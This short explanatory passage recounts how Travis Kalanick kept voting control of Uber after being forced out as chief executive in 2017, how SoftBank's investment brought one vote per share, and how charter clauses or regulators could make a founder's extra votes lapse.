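Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, kept his shares, his board seat and the right to fill other seats after investors forced him out as chief executive in June 2017. That September, a month after Uber hired a new chief executive, he appointed two directors without consulting the rest of the board. The resulting dispute eased when Uber agreed to replace its founders' and early investors' extra votes with one vote per share, as part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank.

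Uber's investors could bargain for this because the company wanted SoftBank's money and Kalanick did not control the board alone. A founder with a majority of votes has no reason to agree unless a regulator makes it part of a settlement. Companies can also adopt a charter clause in advance that cancels a founder's extra votes when the founder stops working there. Such a clause gives the founder a stronger reason to stay, because resigning would mean losing control. A regulator could avoid this side effect by making the extra votes lapse after a serious violation, whether or not the founder resigned.
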